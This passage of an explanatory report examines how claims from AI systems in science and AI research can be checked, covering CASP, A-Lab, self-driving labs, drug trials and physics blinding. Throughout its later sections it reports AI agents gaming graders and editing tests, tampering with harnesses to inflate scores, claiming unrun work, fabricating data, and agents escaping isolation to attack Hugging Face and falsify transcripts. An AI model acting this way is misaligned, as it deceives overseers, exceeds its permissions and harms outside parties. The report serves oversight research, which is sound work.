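Yeung suggests testing the search itself. One batch of searches gave plausible-looking results of up to 100 words, but the same software found only 99 on a problem where 113 was possible, so Yeung discarded the batch. Another test is to give the software several versions of a problem that must all have the same best answer. In one case it returned 88, 87, 86, 84, 88 and 83, so it missed the best answer on at least four of the six versions.

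### How often do agents pass tests without doing the task?

An agent that writes and runs code can often make a test pass without doing what the test's author wanted. NIST, the US standards agency, divides such cases into two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent finds information that gives away the answer, such as a newer version of the software where the bug is already fixed. In grader gaming, it exploits a weakness in the scoring, for example by switching off checks or adding code that handles only the tested cases.

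NIST counts something as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, even if the agent broke no stated rule and didn't understand that the shortcut was unwelcome. This definition makes sense for judging whether a score measures ability, but it means that a high rate of cheating doesn't by itself show that a model is dishonest.

NIST found few successful cheats in its own records. On Cybench, a set of security challenges, agents succeeded by looking up answers online in at least 0.3% of the logs. These cases came from two OpenAI models, three from GPT-5 and one from o3, and NIST found none from the other models it tested. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in public software, agents succeeded by looking up or installing newer code in at least 0.1% of the logs.

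Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured cheating more directly by making common coding tasks impossible. Suppose an agent is told to write a function that adds two numbers, but the test passes only if 2 + 2 equals 5. The agent can't both follow the instructions and pass the test, so any agent that passes has cheated. According to NIST, some leading models cheated in most cases on these benchmarks, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

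That doesn't mean most of their passing work on ordinary tasks is fake, because that share also depends on how often they can succeed honestly. In the vault calculation, g was the chance of an honest success and t the chance of passing by tampering. An impossible task sets g to zero, so it measures only t.

Suppose an agent cheats on half of the tasks it can't do. If it can do 60% of the tasks honestly, it cheats on another 20%, so a quarter of its passing work is fake. On harder tasks, where it can do only 10% honestly, it cheats on 45%, and about 82% of its passing work is fake.

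Rates of cheating also depend on what the agent can see. R&D World, a trade magazine, reports that in 2025 the evaluation group METR tested older models on AI research tasks, some of which let the model see how its work would be scored. On certain such tasks, models exploited the scoring in every attempt. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes security tests with clear rules and an intended route to the solution. All five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to get around the rules, sometimes by doing things the rules explicitly banned. A single figure for how often AI agents cheat would mean little because the results vary so much.

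The tests can also be wrong. R&D World reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after an internal audit found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it examined. A flawed test may reject good work or accept bad work, and an agent honestly trying to satisfy it may write the wrong program.

Evaluators can make cheating harder by cutting off access to the answers. When Scale AI blocked a website that hosted many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%, according to NIST. Evaluators can also keep some tests hidden, which helps reveal both cheating and programs that fit the visible tests too closely.

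Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, studied four systems that work much like AlphaEvolve. They took the programs with the best public scores on a set of programming contest problems and rescored them on private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted the public tests on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

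## Which laboratory and field sciences depend on evidence an AI system could fake?

Anyone with a copy of a program can run it again and see what it does, but a chemist who wants to know what a robot has made needs an instrument and has to trust whoever runs it. This need not be a problem, since people can easily judge a weather forecast as long as the forecaster can't tamper with the thermometer. For each science, it helps to ask what people are claiming, which instrument provides the evidence, who runs that instrument, and whether the AI system could influence its readings.

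A false reading can come from ordinary error, fabrication or someone manipulating the instrument. A badly calibrated thermometer may read five degrees too high, an assistant may write down a temperature that no thermometer showed, or somebody may warm the thermometer with a hair dryer. All three can put the same false number in the notebook. Recalibrating the thermometer exposes the error, and comparing the notebook with the thermometer's log exposes the fabrication. A warmed thermometer's log matches the notebook, so people need a second thermometer that the hair dryer can't reach to detect the manipulation.

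### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Structure prediction means working out the shape from the order of the amino acids. Laboratories find the real shape using X-rays, electron microscopes or magnetic resonance, and this can take months or years.

Researchers have tested prediction methods every two years since 1994 in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. In the latest round, laboratories told the organisers about structures they would soon solve, and the organisers released only the amino-acid sequences, the last of them on 31 July (CASP, 2026). Entrants had to submit their predictions by 31 August, and the laboratories had to deliver their measurements by 1 September. The organisers barred the laboratories from revealing anything earlier in papers,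 databases or conference material. Independent assessors then compared the predictions with the measurements. Assessors can't enter the categories they judge, and entrants must not contact them directly.

Entrants in this contest can't look up the answer, alter the measurement or lobby the judge. The judge can score a method without knowing how it works. In 2024, more than 100 groups submitted over 120,000 models for more than 150 targets.

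Withholding the answers has become more important as AI models have absorbed more published biology. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang describes a recent benchmark in which general-purpose models were given the tasks from early CASP contests and beat the best automated methods of that time. But those structures have been public for many years, and Ouyang argues that the models remember known proteins instead of working out how they fold. Zheng (2026) found in *Dream-Folding-Bench* that coding agents predicted structures reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, and much less accurately without it. Using databases is a legitimate way to predict a new protein's structure, but it makes a test on old proteins hard to interpret because the answer may be in the database.

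Many predictions in the contest rivalled experimental accuracy by 2020, and in 2024, according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, the entrants missed none of the basic folds of single protein units. They did much worse on antibodies attached to their targets. For RNA, a molecule similar to DNA, methods based on deep learning were usually no better than older ones. In 2026 the organisers looked for proteins whose structures are hard for AlphaFold 3 to predict, so scores from that round don't measure how well the methods do on an average protein. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026) that a team from Nankai University and a supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including complexes of immune proteins.

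Predictions can still influence how researchers interpret measurements in one way. To work out a structure from an X-ray pattern, they often start from a predicted shape. In 2020 a German laboratory that had been stuck on one protein for about a decade solved it with the help of an AlphaFold prediction made for the contest. A wrong starting shape can bias the result towards itself. Crystallographers guard against this by fitting the structure without some of the measurements, often 5–10%, and then testing it against those.

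A method can predict a protein's shape correctly while the person using it is wrong about what the protein does in a living cell, and CASP's scores for shape wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Materials discovery

A-Lab is a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that tries to make new solid materials. It takes its targets from the Materials Project, a database of known and computed materials. Robots mix powders, heat them and scan the product with X-rays. Software then compares the scan with the pattern expected from the target, decides whether the attempt worked, and changes the recipe if it didn't. In November 2023 the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days, and 43 with some human help.

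Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reviewed all 43 products and concluded that none was new. They thought the software had misidentified most of them and that other chemists had already reported the rest.

The main problem was disorder, where different elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. Table salt, for example, consists of sodium and chlorine atoms in a regular grid, and it becomes disordered if potassium replaces some of the sodium at random. The Materials Project contains no disordered materials, so its predictions give each element its own fixed positions. A predicted material can therefore look new when it is an idealised version of a known disordered material. Leeman and colleagues thought this was likely for about two-thirds of the claimed successes.

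An X-ray pattern may not show whether a sample contains the target material. X-rays respond to the number of electrons in an atom, so elements with similar numbers, such as manganese and iron, are hard to tell apart. Different structures can also produce the same pattern, so even an excellent match doesn't prove that the target is there. A match is easy to find when the target is the only material considered. Leeman and colleagues recommend testing whether known materials, including leftover ingredients and simpler compounds of the same elements, explain the pattern equally well.

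In a 2026 correction, *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the A-Lab team explained that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also reanalysed the patterns of the other 40 by hand, confirmed the software's conclusion for 36, and found four inconclusive. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of robotic laboratories, gives the amended count as 36 compounds from 57 targets, or 63%.

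The most striking claim, that a robot had discovered dozens of materials unknown to science, has not held up. The claim that the robot usually made the intended material is better supported, since reviewers examined the new analysis. But Leeman and colleagues had judged most of the products misidentified, and the correction doesn't resolve that disagreement. Further analysis of the same X-ray patterns may not resolve it either. Other instruments can measure which elements a sample contains, but if the powder is a mixture, they give only its average composition.

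A-Lab's software misread genuine patterns, and nobody has suggested that the lab faked anything. Outsiders could find the errors because they had the patterns to study. If the lab had altered the patterns, even a careful analysis would have relied on false data.

Other systems have since prompted similar disputes. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes a critique of GNoME, Google DeepMind's large collection of predicted crystals, which found little evidence that the predictions were simultaneously new, credible and useful. A 2026 paper cited in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) argues that MatterGen, a model that generates candidate materials, "predicts compounds from the training dataset". Novelty is hard to check in this field because it requires comparing a material with everything chemists have already made, and the databases lack many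 known materials, especially disordered ones.

### Self-driving laboratories

A-Lab is one of a growing number of self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the result determines what to try next. The strength of their evidence depends greatly on the claim it is meant to support.

One early platform, described by Ding and colleagues, made thin films that carry electric charge. It varied the composition and processing of each film, measured how well charge moved through it, and used the result to choose the next film. The instrument measured something very close to the property people wanted, so if the software wrongly predicted that a film would perform well, the reading was low and the search moved on. More recently, a platform called Rainbow used four robotic modules to carry out 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals, searching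 for bright, pure colours at six target energies.

Explanations are harder to check. In some newer laboratories, a language model does the planning. It may follow a correct procedure and get a genuine measurement, then explain it incorrectly. The experiment shows only what happened, and nothing in the loop tests the explanation. Asking another model to judge the explanation may not help much. The developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent built on GPT-4, found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell ChemCrow's correct results from its flawed ones. In Li's view, the operators of a self-driving laboratory can claim that it made or improved something under stated conditions, but not that the thing is new, that they know how it works or that it is ready for use.

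These laboratories also resemble the SmartVault in that the software searches for high readings and controls the equipment that produces them. Suppose a platform is used to find films that conduct electricity well, and the software can choose how hard to press a metal probe onto each film. Pressing hard enough might push the probe through the film and into a metal plate underneath. The reading would then jump, and a search for high readings would keep that setting.

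The operators can protect themselves by sending some samples to a laboratory that the software has no connection to. If 5% of the readings were badly wrong, remeasuring 60 samples chosen at random would include at least one bad reading about 95% of the time. The operators should also remeasure the highest-scoring samples, because a search for high readings tends to pick out those that are wrongly high.

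This separation means people no longer have to trust the system's use of the probe. While the system controls the probe, a good reading may show only that it found a good way to press it, but when somebody else measures the film, the system can raise the reading only by changing the film. That is much closer to the position of a CASP entrant, although the film is a physical object with a real conductivity.

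The biomedical data scientist James Zou told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that automated laboratories are still limited mostly to some kinds of chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate. Automation can also be prohibitively expensive. Because of these limits, people still run most of the instruments in biology.

### Error, fabrication and control

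There is good evidence of ordinary error by AI systems in laboratories, and A-Lab is the clearest example.

AI systems can also fabricate data, at least when asked. In 2023 three Italian eye surgeons asked GPT-4 to create clinical trial records that would favour one operation over another. It produced results for 300 invented patients that contradicted the findings of real trials. Specialists who screened the data noticed three flaws that a more careful forger could have avoided: many patients' names didn't fit their recorded sex, vision before surgery was unrelated to vision after it, and suspiciously many ages ended in 7 or 8.

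Models sometimes make up work without being asked to. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model often claimed to have run code when it had no way to run any. This happened in conversation, not in a laboratory, but an AI research assistant that invents a program's output might also invent a measurement. Researchers should therefore take readings from the instrument's own files rather than from the assistant's summary.

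The same problem arises with human researchers. A much-discussed paper in 2024 reported that an AI tool had greatly increased discoveries by materials scientists at a large company. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the paper's author had been a student, announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" (quoted in an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, 2025). Readers couldn't have checked the figures themselves because they had no access to the company's records.

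The evidence that AI systems might tamper with instruments they control comes from software, where coding agents have altered the tests meant to judge them. Ding and colleagues' account of self-driving laboratories describes misread patterns and missing instruments, but no system that tampered with its own equipment. This offers some reassurance about present systems but less about stronger ones, because the laboratories in that account mostly ran narrow searches over recipes, and a search that can vary only temperature and composition has few ways to interfere with an X-ray machine.

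### Drug discovery

A new drug passes through a series of tests, each of a bigger claim than the last, from "this compound blocks this protein" to "patients who take it do better".

The first test is usually an assay, a small experiment that gives a quick signal, such as a change in the light from a dish. Some compounds change the light without affecting the target protein, because they glow, clump together or react with the other chemicals. In 2010 the chemists Jonathan Baell and Georgina Holloway published a list of molecular patterns that cause false positives in many different assays.

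Suppose a company screens 100,000 compounds, of which 100 work. The assay detects 90 of those, but it also passes 0.5% of the others, or about 500 compounds that don't work. Only 15% of the compounds that pass actually work. If the company then tests those compounds with a second assay that uses a different method and has the same error rates, about 81 that work and two or three that don't will remain, so 97% work. This assumes the two assays make unrelated mistakes.

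An AI system that designs compounds to get the highest signal from one assay may learn to design compounds that produce a false signal. Denying the system access to the laboratory doesn't prevent this, because the compound itself causes the false signal, just as Carmichael numbers, which are composite, pass the Fermat primality test without any tampering. Detecting these compounds requires a different assay, preferably one that played no part in the design.

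A drug may do what its designers intended and still fail to help patients. Doctors once gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because irregular heartbeats predicted sudden death and the drugs suppressed them. Instruments correctly recorded the steadier heartbeats, but when a large American trial compared the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo.

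A good clinical trial is much like CASP. Researchers assign the drug at random, neither the patients nor their doctors know who got it until the trial is over, and the hospitals that record the results didn't design the drug. Rentosertib, a lung disease drug that Insilico Medicine developed using AI, went through a trial of this kind with 71 patients in China. In results published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. This is weak evidence of benefit because the groups had fewer than 20 patients each and the trial was designed mainly to test safety, not because of doubts about what the AI knew.

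Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, shows a similar division of labour at an earlier stage. It read the literature, proposed an existing glaucoma drug as a treatment for a common cause of blindness, and analysed the data, but people ran the experiments on cells. Those experiments can support a claim about cells, but showing that the drug works in patients would require a clinical trial.

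A drug trial would give less protection against faked evidence if the AI system that designed the drug also helped run the trial. A company might use one AI model to design a cancer drug, choose which patients to enrol and measure tumours on their scans. If the model could infer from side effects who was taking the drug, it could record their tumours as slightly smaller than they were. Someone who didn't know which patients got the drug could remeasure the scans, but a biased choice of patients would be hard to correct.

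### Particle physics

Physicists often use blinded analysis, in which they decide how to select and process the data before they look at the part that contains the result.

Some physicists fix their analysis before seeing the result, because someone who can see it may unintentionally keep adjusting the analysis until the answer looks right. Suppose there is nothing to find, and each way of analysing the data has a 5% chance of showing a false signal. A physicist who tries 20 unrelated ways and reports the best has a 64% chance of finding one. Particle physicists therefore demand much stronger evidence before they announce a discovery, with roughly a 1 in 3.5 million chance of so large a signal arising by luck. But an AI agent that tried a million unrelated analyses would have about a 25% chance of passing that threshold. Fixing a single analysis in advance keeps the chance at 1 in 3.5 million.

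A collaboration at Fermilab, near Chicago, used an unusually physical version of this method to measure the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Two physicists from outside the collaboration set the clock that the measurement depended on to a slightly wrong speed and kept the true speed secret, so nobody doing the analysis could tell how close the answer was to any theory's prediction. After finishing the analysis in 2021, the collaboration opened an envelope containing the true speed and used it to convert its result.

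Blinding guards against wishful analysis, but it can't detect false data. False data can be convincing, as a neighbouring field has shown. In September 2010, a few members of LIGO, which detects ripples in space called gravitational waves, secretly used the detectors' controls to move the mirrors as a passing wave would. Their colleagues spent months analysing the signal and wrote a paper about it before learning in March 2011 that it was a drill. When a real wave arrived in 2015, the team had to make sure nobody had faked it.

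AI systems already help choose which data some physicists keep. At the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, bunches of protons cross up to 40 million times a second, and the detectors can permanently record only a tiny fraction of the results. An automatic system called the trigger selects what to keep, using neural networks for some of the choices, and physicists can never examine what it discards. As a safeguard, they also keep a random sample of ordinary collisions. The collider also has two large detectors run by separate teams. Both teams found the Higgs boson in 2012, and an error or a trick in one detector's software would not have produced the same signal in the other's data.

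### Economic and public policy

A policy can change the records that people use to judge it. In 2014 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs examined a hospital in Phoenix, where managers' pay depended partly on short waiting times. For a sample of 226 veterans, official records showed an average wait of 24 days for a first appointment, but the real average was 115 days. About 1,700 other veterans were waiting but were not on the official list.

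Crime records can also mislead when everyone is honest. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report half of them. If a new policy cuts burglaries to 800 but makes reporting easier, so that victims report three-quarters, recorded burglaries rise from 500 to 600 and the policy looks like a failure. A policy that left burglaries at 1,000 but made reporting more tedious could look like a success, because recorded burglaries would fall to 400 if victims reported only 40%.

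If an AI system ran the police website and its owners judged it by recorded crime, it could lower the figure without inventing or deleting any reports. It could make the crime-reporting form longer, so that fewer people would complete it.

Random assignment, though useful in drug trials, doesn't solve this problem. The city could try the new website in half its districts, chosen by lot. Recorded burglaries would fall only in those districts, and the comparison would correctly show that the website caused the fall, but not whether fewer burglaries had taken place. To find that out, the city would need a measurement that the website couldn't affect. For example, Britain's statistics office regularly asks a large sample of people whether they have been victims of crime, including crimes they didn't report to the police.

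Few policy outcomes are as easy to count as burglaries, and surveys contain errors. A policy may also take ten years to work, and its designers may have changed the survey by then. A government that wanted to let AI systems design policies would do well to choose the measurements first and have another body collect them.

### A ladder of checks

Ding and colleagues rank methods of checking on eight levels, by soundness and by resistance to gaming, meaning how hard it is for a system to pass the check without making the claim true. They think the two rise together.

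| Rung | Check | Where people use it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formal verifier | Theorem proving |
| II | Tests that a computer runs | Coding |
| III | Physical measurement or simulator | Self-driving laboratories |
| IV | Citations and sources | Reviews of the literature |
| V | Learned scores and other stand-ins for the goal | Agents that repeatedly improve their own score |
| VI | Human experts' judgement | Research by people and AI together |
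| VII | Agreement among AI agents, and their logs | Teams of agents |
| VIII | A model's own opinion | AI models as judges |

They found that much of the research on autonomous AI scientists relies on the bottom four rungs, while the strongest checks are on the top three. They searched for work on these systems published from 2023 to June 2026 and found 125 separate records, of which 35 met their definition. They read 26 papers in full, including 24 on working systems, and recorded details such as what the developers had released and how they had checked that a result was new. Of the 24 systems, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any check for novelty.

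Nine of the systems were reported to feed their results back into their next step. Seven relied on an internal measure, such as a benchmark score, and for another the feedback loop was only claimed. The ninth, a 2020 materials platform called CAMEO, used a physical measurement to choose the next experiment.

These figures are rough. One person did the coding, and a second coder, who worked only from the abstracts of ten papers, agreed 90% of the time on what the developers had released but only 50% of the time on how autonomous the system was. The sample is mostly computational research on AI, with a few systems from the laboratory sciences for contrast. The coders didn't assign a rung to each system, so the survey's finding about weak checks is a judgement about whole areas of research, not a count of systems.

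The ladder puts physical measurement near the top because persuasion has no effect on matter. That ranking is right when the system can't tamper with the instrument. The vault's camera is also a physical instrument, so it would sit on the same rung, yet it fails the ladder's own criterion of resistance to gaming. A sound type of check can still be gamed, so people need to know who controls a check as well as what type it is.

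Ding and colleagues stress that one system can need several rungs. An astronomy agent may choose where to point a telescope, and the next observation shows whether the choice was good. If the agent then explains what a star's spectrum means, often nothing checks the explanation. They warn that people tend to trust a weaker claim more when it appears beside a well-checked one. Something similar happened with A-Lab's original report, where the claim of novelty seemed more credible because the robots really had made dozens of powders.

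The ranking alone can also mislead about a model's confidence in its own work. Ding and colleagues put this confidence in the bottom group of checks, because a model can be confidently wrong about a protein unlike any it has seen. But CASP's organisers compared entrants' estimates of their own accuracy with withheld experimental results, and report that the estimates have been "consistently reliable". An overseer could reasonably use such an estimate for a similar protein, but would be relying on a track record established by other people's measurements.

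### Testing as the bottleneck

Independent measurement takes time, and AI is increasing the demand for it. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25% reported a smaller one.

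Checking also takes some of the time that AI saves. Of the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's work, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and most of its authors work for Google, which sells AI. It also measured scientists' beliefs about their bottlenecks rather than timing them. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if generating ideas has become much easier but running experiments hasn't. For example, Codreanu told Hall that checking a protein's predicted function requires making the protein in a laboratory and testing it in a living system. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and funders.

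A laboratory with a long backlog could shorten it by letting the AI system that proposes samples also test them. This would save the most time where measurement is slowest, but it would remove the separation between proposing and measuring that makes the measurements useful. Laboratories could automate the instruments and still keep that separation, for example by having a second system, under different control, measure the samples without knowing which results anyone hopes for.

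### Where each science falls

The same science often appears more than once below, because the answers depend on the claim and on who does the measuring.

| Claim | What shows it | Who runs the instrument | Could the AI system influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A protein has the predicted shape | X-rays, electron microscopy or magnetic resonance | Laboratories that withhold their results, as in CASP | Only if people use its prediction to interpret the data |
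| A protein does a certain job in the body | Experiments on cells and animals | Biologists | Little, unless it also runs or analyses the experiments |
| A robot made the intended material | X-ray pattern and software | The robotic laboratory, as in A-Lab | Yes, unless outsiders test the sample |
| The material is new to science | Comparison with everything already known | Outside chemists | Little, if they have their own samples |
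| A film conducts electricity well | Electrical probe | A self-driving laboratory | Yes, if it controls the probe |
| A compound blocks a protein | Assay | A drug company's laboratory | Yes, by designing a compound that fools the assay |
| Patients do better on a drug | Blinded, randomised trial | Hospitals | Little, unless it chooses patients or reads their scans |
| A new particle exists | Detector and blinded analysis | Large teams of physicists | Partly, through the software that chooses which data to keep |
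| A policy reduced crime | Police records | The body that the policy affects | Yes, if it can change how people report crime |
| A policy reduced crime | Survey of victims | A separate statistics office | Little, unless it helps run the survey |

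## Can AI research by AI systems be judged by its results?

Machine learning research looks like a formal subject. A trained model is a file of numbers, and a benchmark is a fixed list of questions with a scoring rule. Anyone who has both can calculate the model's score and should get nearly the same answer. Checking a narrow claim about a model's score is much like checking a proof, and the overseer doesn't need to know how anyone trained the model.

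The overseer often gets only the score. The agent that reports it may have written the training code, run the test, kept the logs and controlled the machine. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) describes an example in which two lines of code, hidden among ordinary changes, replace the measured accuracy with a perfect 1.0 just before the program saves it. An overseer who reads the saved file is in the same position as the vault's owner watching a doctored camera feed.

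A correct score may not support the conclusion an agent draws from it. Ding and colleagues point out that the agent may have compared its method with a weak baseline or reported only the best of many attempts.

### Four results, from easy to hard to check

| Claim | How other people can check it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This code trains a model to a set standard in record time | Run the code several times on their own machines | The code may have used the test questions in training |
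| This model scores 90% on a test | Have a third party run the model on questions the agent has never had | The test may not measure what people want |
| This part of the model causes it to give certain answers | Alter that part and see whether the answers change | A different explanation may predict the same changes |
| This model will behave well in situations nobody has observed | No direct check is possible in advance | The model may behave differently there |

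Repeating a training run matters because training involves random choices. Suppose a method's scores have a standard deviation of about two points across runs. The best of 20 runs will be nearly four points above the average, so an agent can seem to make progress by rerunning the same method. The apparent gain will mostly disappear when someone else averages 20 new runs.

A third party can protect a test by keeping its questions secret, much as CASP's organisers withhold protein structures. The test must also limit how many models the agent can submit, so that the agent can't learn about the questions from its scores. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair because, as NIST points out, they penalise models that follow the intent of the instructions more closely.

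The third claim belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Carlsmith mentions work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on a model that sometimes worked backwards to a false answer while writing out misleading reasoning. The researchers altered the internal features they thought responsible and checked that the model's behaviour changed as expected. Such a test can refute an explanation, but an explanation that passes has been checked only in the cases the researchers tried.

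### Why a test score can't settle future behaviour

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and its most important claims are of the fourth kind. According to *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, researchers who want to make a model more capable can usually measure what they care about, adjust the training and measure again. Alignment researchers can't safely put a powerful model where it could cause serious harm and wait to see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge what the results imply.

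Suppose one model always behaves well, while another behaves well except when it has a real chance to take control of its owner's computers. If researchers never give either model that chance, both could get the same score on every test. Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly passed laboratory emissions tests but polluted more on the road. More realistic tests would help, but a model might still detect that it was being tested.

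Rare failures are a problem even when the tests are a fair sample of ordinary use. As with random tests of software, passing every test shows only that the failure rate is probably below some limit. A model that passed 10,000 tests without a failure could plausibly still fail 300,000 times a day if people used it a billion times a day. That figure doesn't include failures in new kinds of situations.

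### Agents that claimed success without evidence

In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) gave a research agent eight tasks, such as training a model. The agent was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Its prompts told it to reflect on and criticise its work, but nothing checked its claims. The agent claimed success on all eight tasks, but Chen could not find a record of a finished run with the required files for any of them.

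This doesn't prove that the agent did nothing, because logging was optional in that setup. Chen also ran each task only once, reasoning that a record either exists or doesn't. But an agent might produce a record on one attempt and not on the next, so eight runs can't establish how often this happens.

Chen's remedy, EviBound, checks the plan for each task before the agent starts and looks for the required records afterwards. Seven of the eight tasks passed, and the system blocked the other because its plan contained placeholders instead of real values. Passing means the run finished and the files exist. Some tasks also require a result within a stated range, but an agent that logged a wrong number within that range would still pass.

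### Agents that changed how they were tested

Some agents try to improve themselves by rewriting their own harness, the software that runs a language model, tests it, records its scores and decides which version to keep. Wang and colleagues had an AI auditor examine published runs from four such systems, as well as ScientistOne, a research agent that edits its workspace but doesn't redesign its harness. The auditor reported tampering in all five. The share of steps with at least one finding ranged from 18.3% for AFlow to 84.6% for ADAS.

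Here "tampering" means breaking a condition that the harness should meet, such as the recorded score matching the measured one. The agent's intentions don't matter, so an honest mistake can count. For example, an agent might make its harness skip questions that crash the program. If 60 of 100 answers were correct and the harness now skips 20 of the wrong ones, the score rises from 60% to 75% although performance on the task hasn't improved.

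The percentages are uncertain because the auditor makes mistakes. In a test with planted edits, it found about 75% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless edits. If these false flags were independent, it would report tampering in about 48% of steps that contained ten harmless edits and no tampering. The highest rates may therefore include many false alarms.

In HyperAgents and DGM, the two systems with the longest runs, the final best agents had inherited an average of 5.2 and 3.5 flagged edits, respectively. Some of these edits dated from the first ten steps and survived to the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 steps. An early edit that inflates scores could last because versions that keep it would look better than versions without it.

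An overseer can test the final agent with a scoring program that it has never been able to edit. This would correct the final score, but it wouldn't recover better versions that the system had discarded because their accurate scores were lower than the inflated scores of other versions.

### Agents that tried to learn how they were scored

In July 2026 OpenAI tested agents on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a secret string of characters. AI research often uses the same setup, in which many agents work on a company's computers for a score that another program awards.

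METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing AI models and data. Their reasoning showed they recognised that the attack was not part of their assigned tasks.

Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct string for any task without solving it. But they expected the scorer to read the transcripts of their work and reject any string obtained in the wrong way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. In fact, OpenAI's scorer didn't read the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings they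 already had.

A correct string was supposed to be evidence that an agent could break into a program. Once the agents could produce the string in another way, it was no longer evidence of that, and an overseer would have needed the transcripts to tell how an agent had produced it.

The agents had falsified some of those too. The investigators found false outputs in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%. All were small trials that were easy to notice, but more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were trying to fool the automated scorer.

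OpenAI set the investigation's dates and scope, and the investigators had six days on its premises. They had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the incident, though Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The counts are therefore approximate, but the investigators could directly read many of the messages and much of the reasoning of the agents they were investigating.

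### Judging the output or the process

An overseer can judge the output of AI research by rerunning an experiment, or judge the process behind it by reading a transcript. Carlsmith argues that process matters more as outputs become harder to check. The overseer then has to predict how a system that does well on checkable work will behave on work that is hard to check.

People can study how a system behaves on problems they can check to predict how it will do on problems they can't. Suppose they can mark physics problems at levels 1 and 2 of difficulty, but not level 3. They could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to expect good work on level 3. This reasoning fails if the model is scheming, because it might work honestly only where it expects people to check.

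The other way is to look at the model's reasoning or internal activity for signs of what it is trying to do. This worked fairly well in the Hugging Face investigation. Agents that sought to falsify records of their actions made little effort to change their written reasoning, so the investigators could use it to work out their motives. Another system might hide its motives better.

People can also use AI to help them judge outputs, for example by splitting a question into smaller parts or having two models argue opposite sides. Carlsmith thinks such help probably has limits. A large team of untrained online workers would probably struggle to judge new work in string theory, even with AI systems debating it for them.

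### The case for delegating alignment research

Carlsmith wants AI systems to do alignment research because human researchers are few and slow, and AI may soon speed up the development of more powerful models. The first goal would be a system that does this research safely and as well as the best human experts. People could reach that goal without being able to judge a superintelligence's work.

Some people are hopeful because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. If human researchers could eventually solve the alignment problem alone, they would have to be able to recognise a solution. Carlsmith accepts this only for solutions that people produce. A researcher reading a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, but may not have good reason to think the same of an AI system.

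Carlsmith relies more on experiments. Much alignment research tests how models behave, and other researchers can rerun the tests. Researchers can also inspect and change a model's internal workings far more freely than neuroscientists can a brain's, and they get results at computer speed. Carlsmith expects this work to be about as easy to evaluate as biology or physics, which have a good record of settling disagreements.

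What Carlsmith calls conceptual research is harder to judge, because people can't rely on experiments or formal proofs. Examples include deciding which dangers to prepare for and judging whether an argument for a model's safety is sound. As in philosophy, people can think and argue about such questions for a long time without agreeing.

Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first and using it to improve people's judgement. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people find more of them with an AI system's help. They could also keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce those results.

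### The case against relying on it

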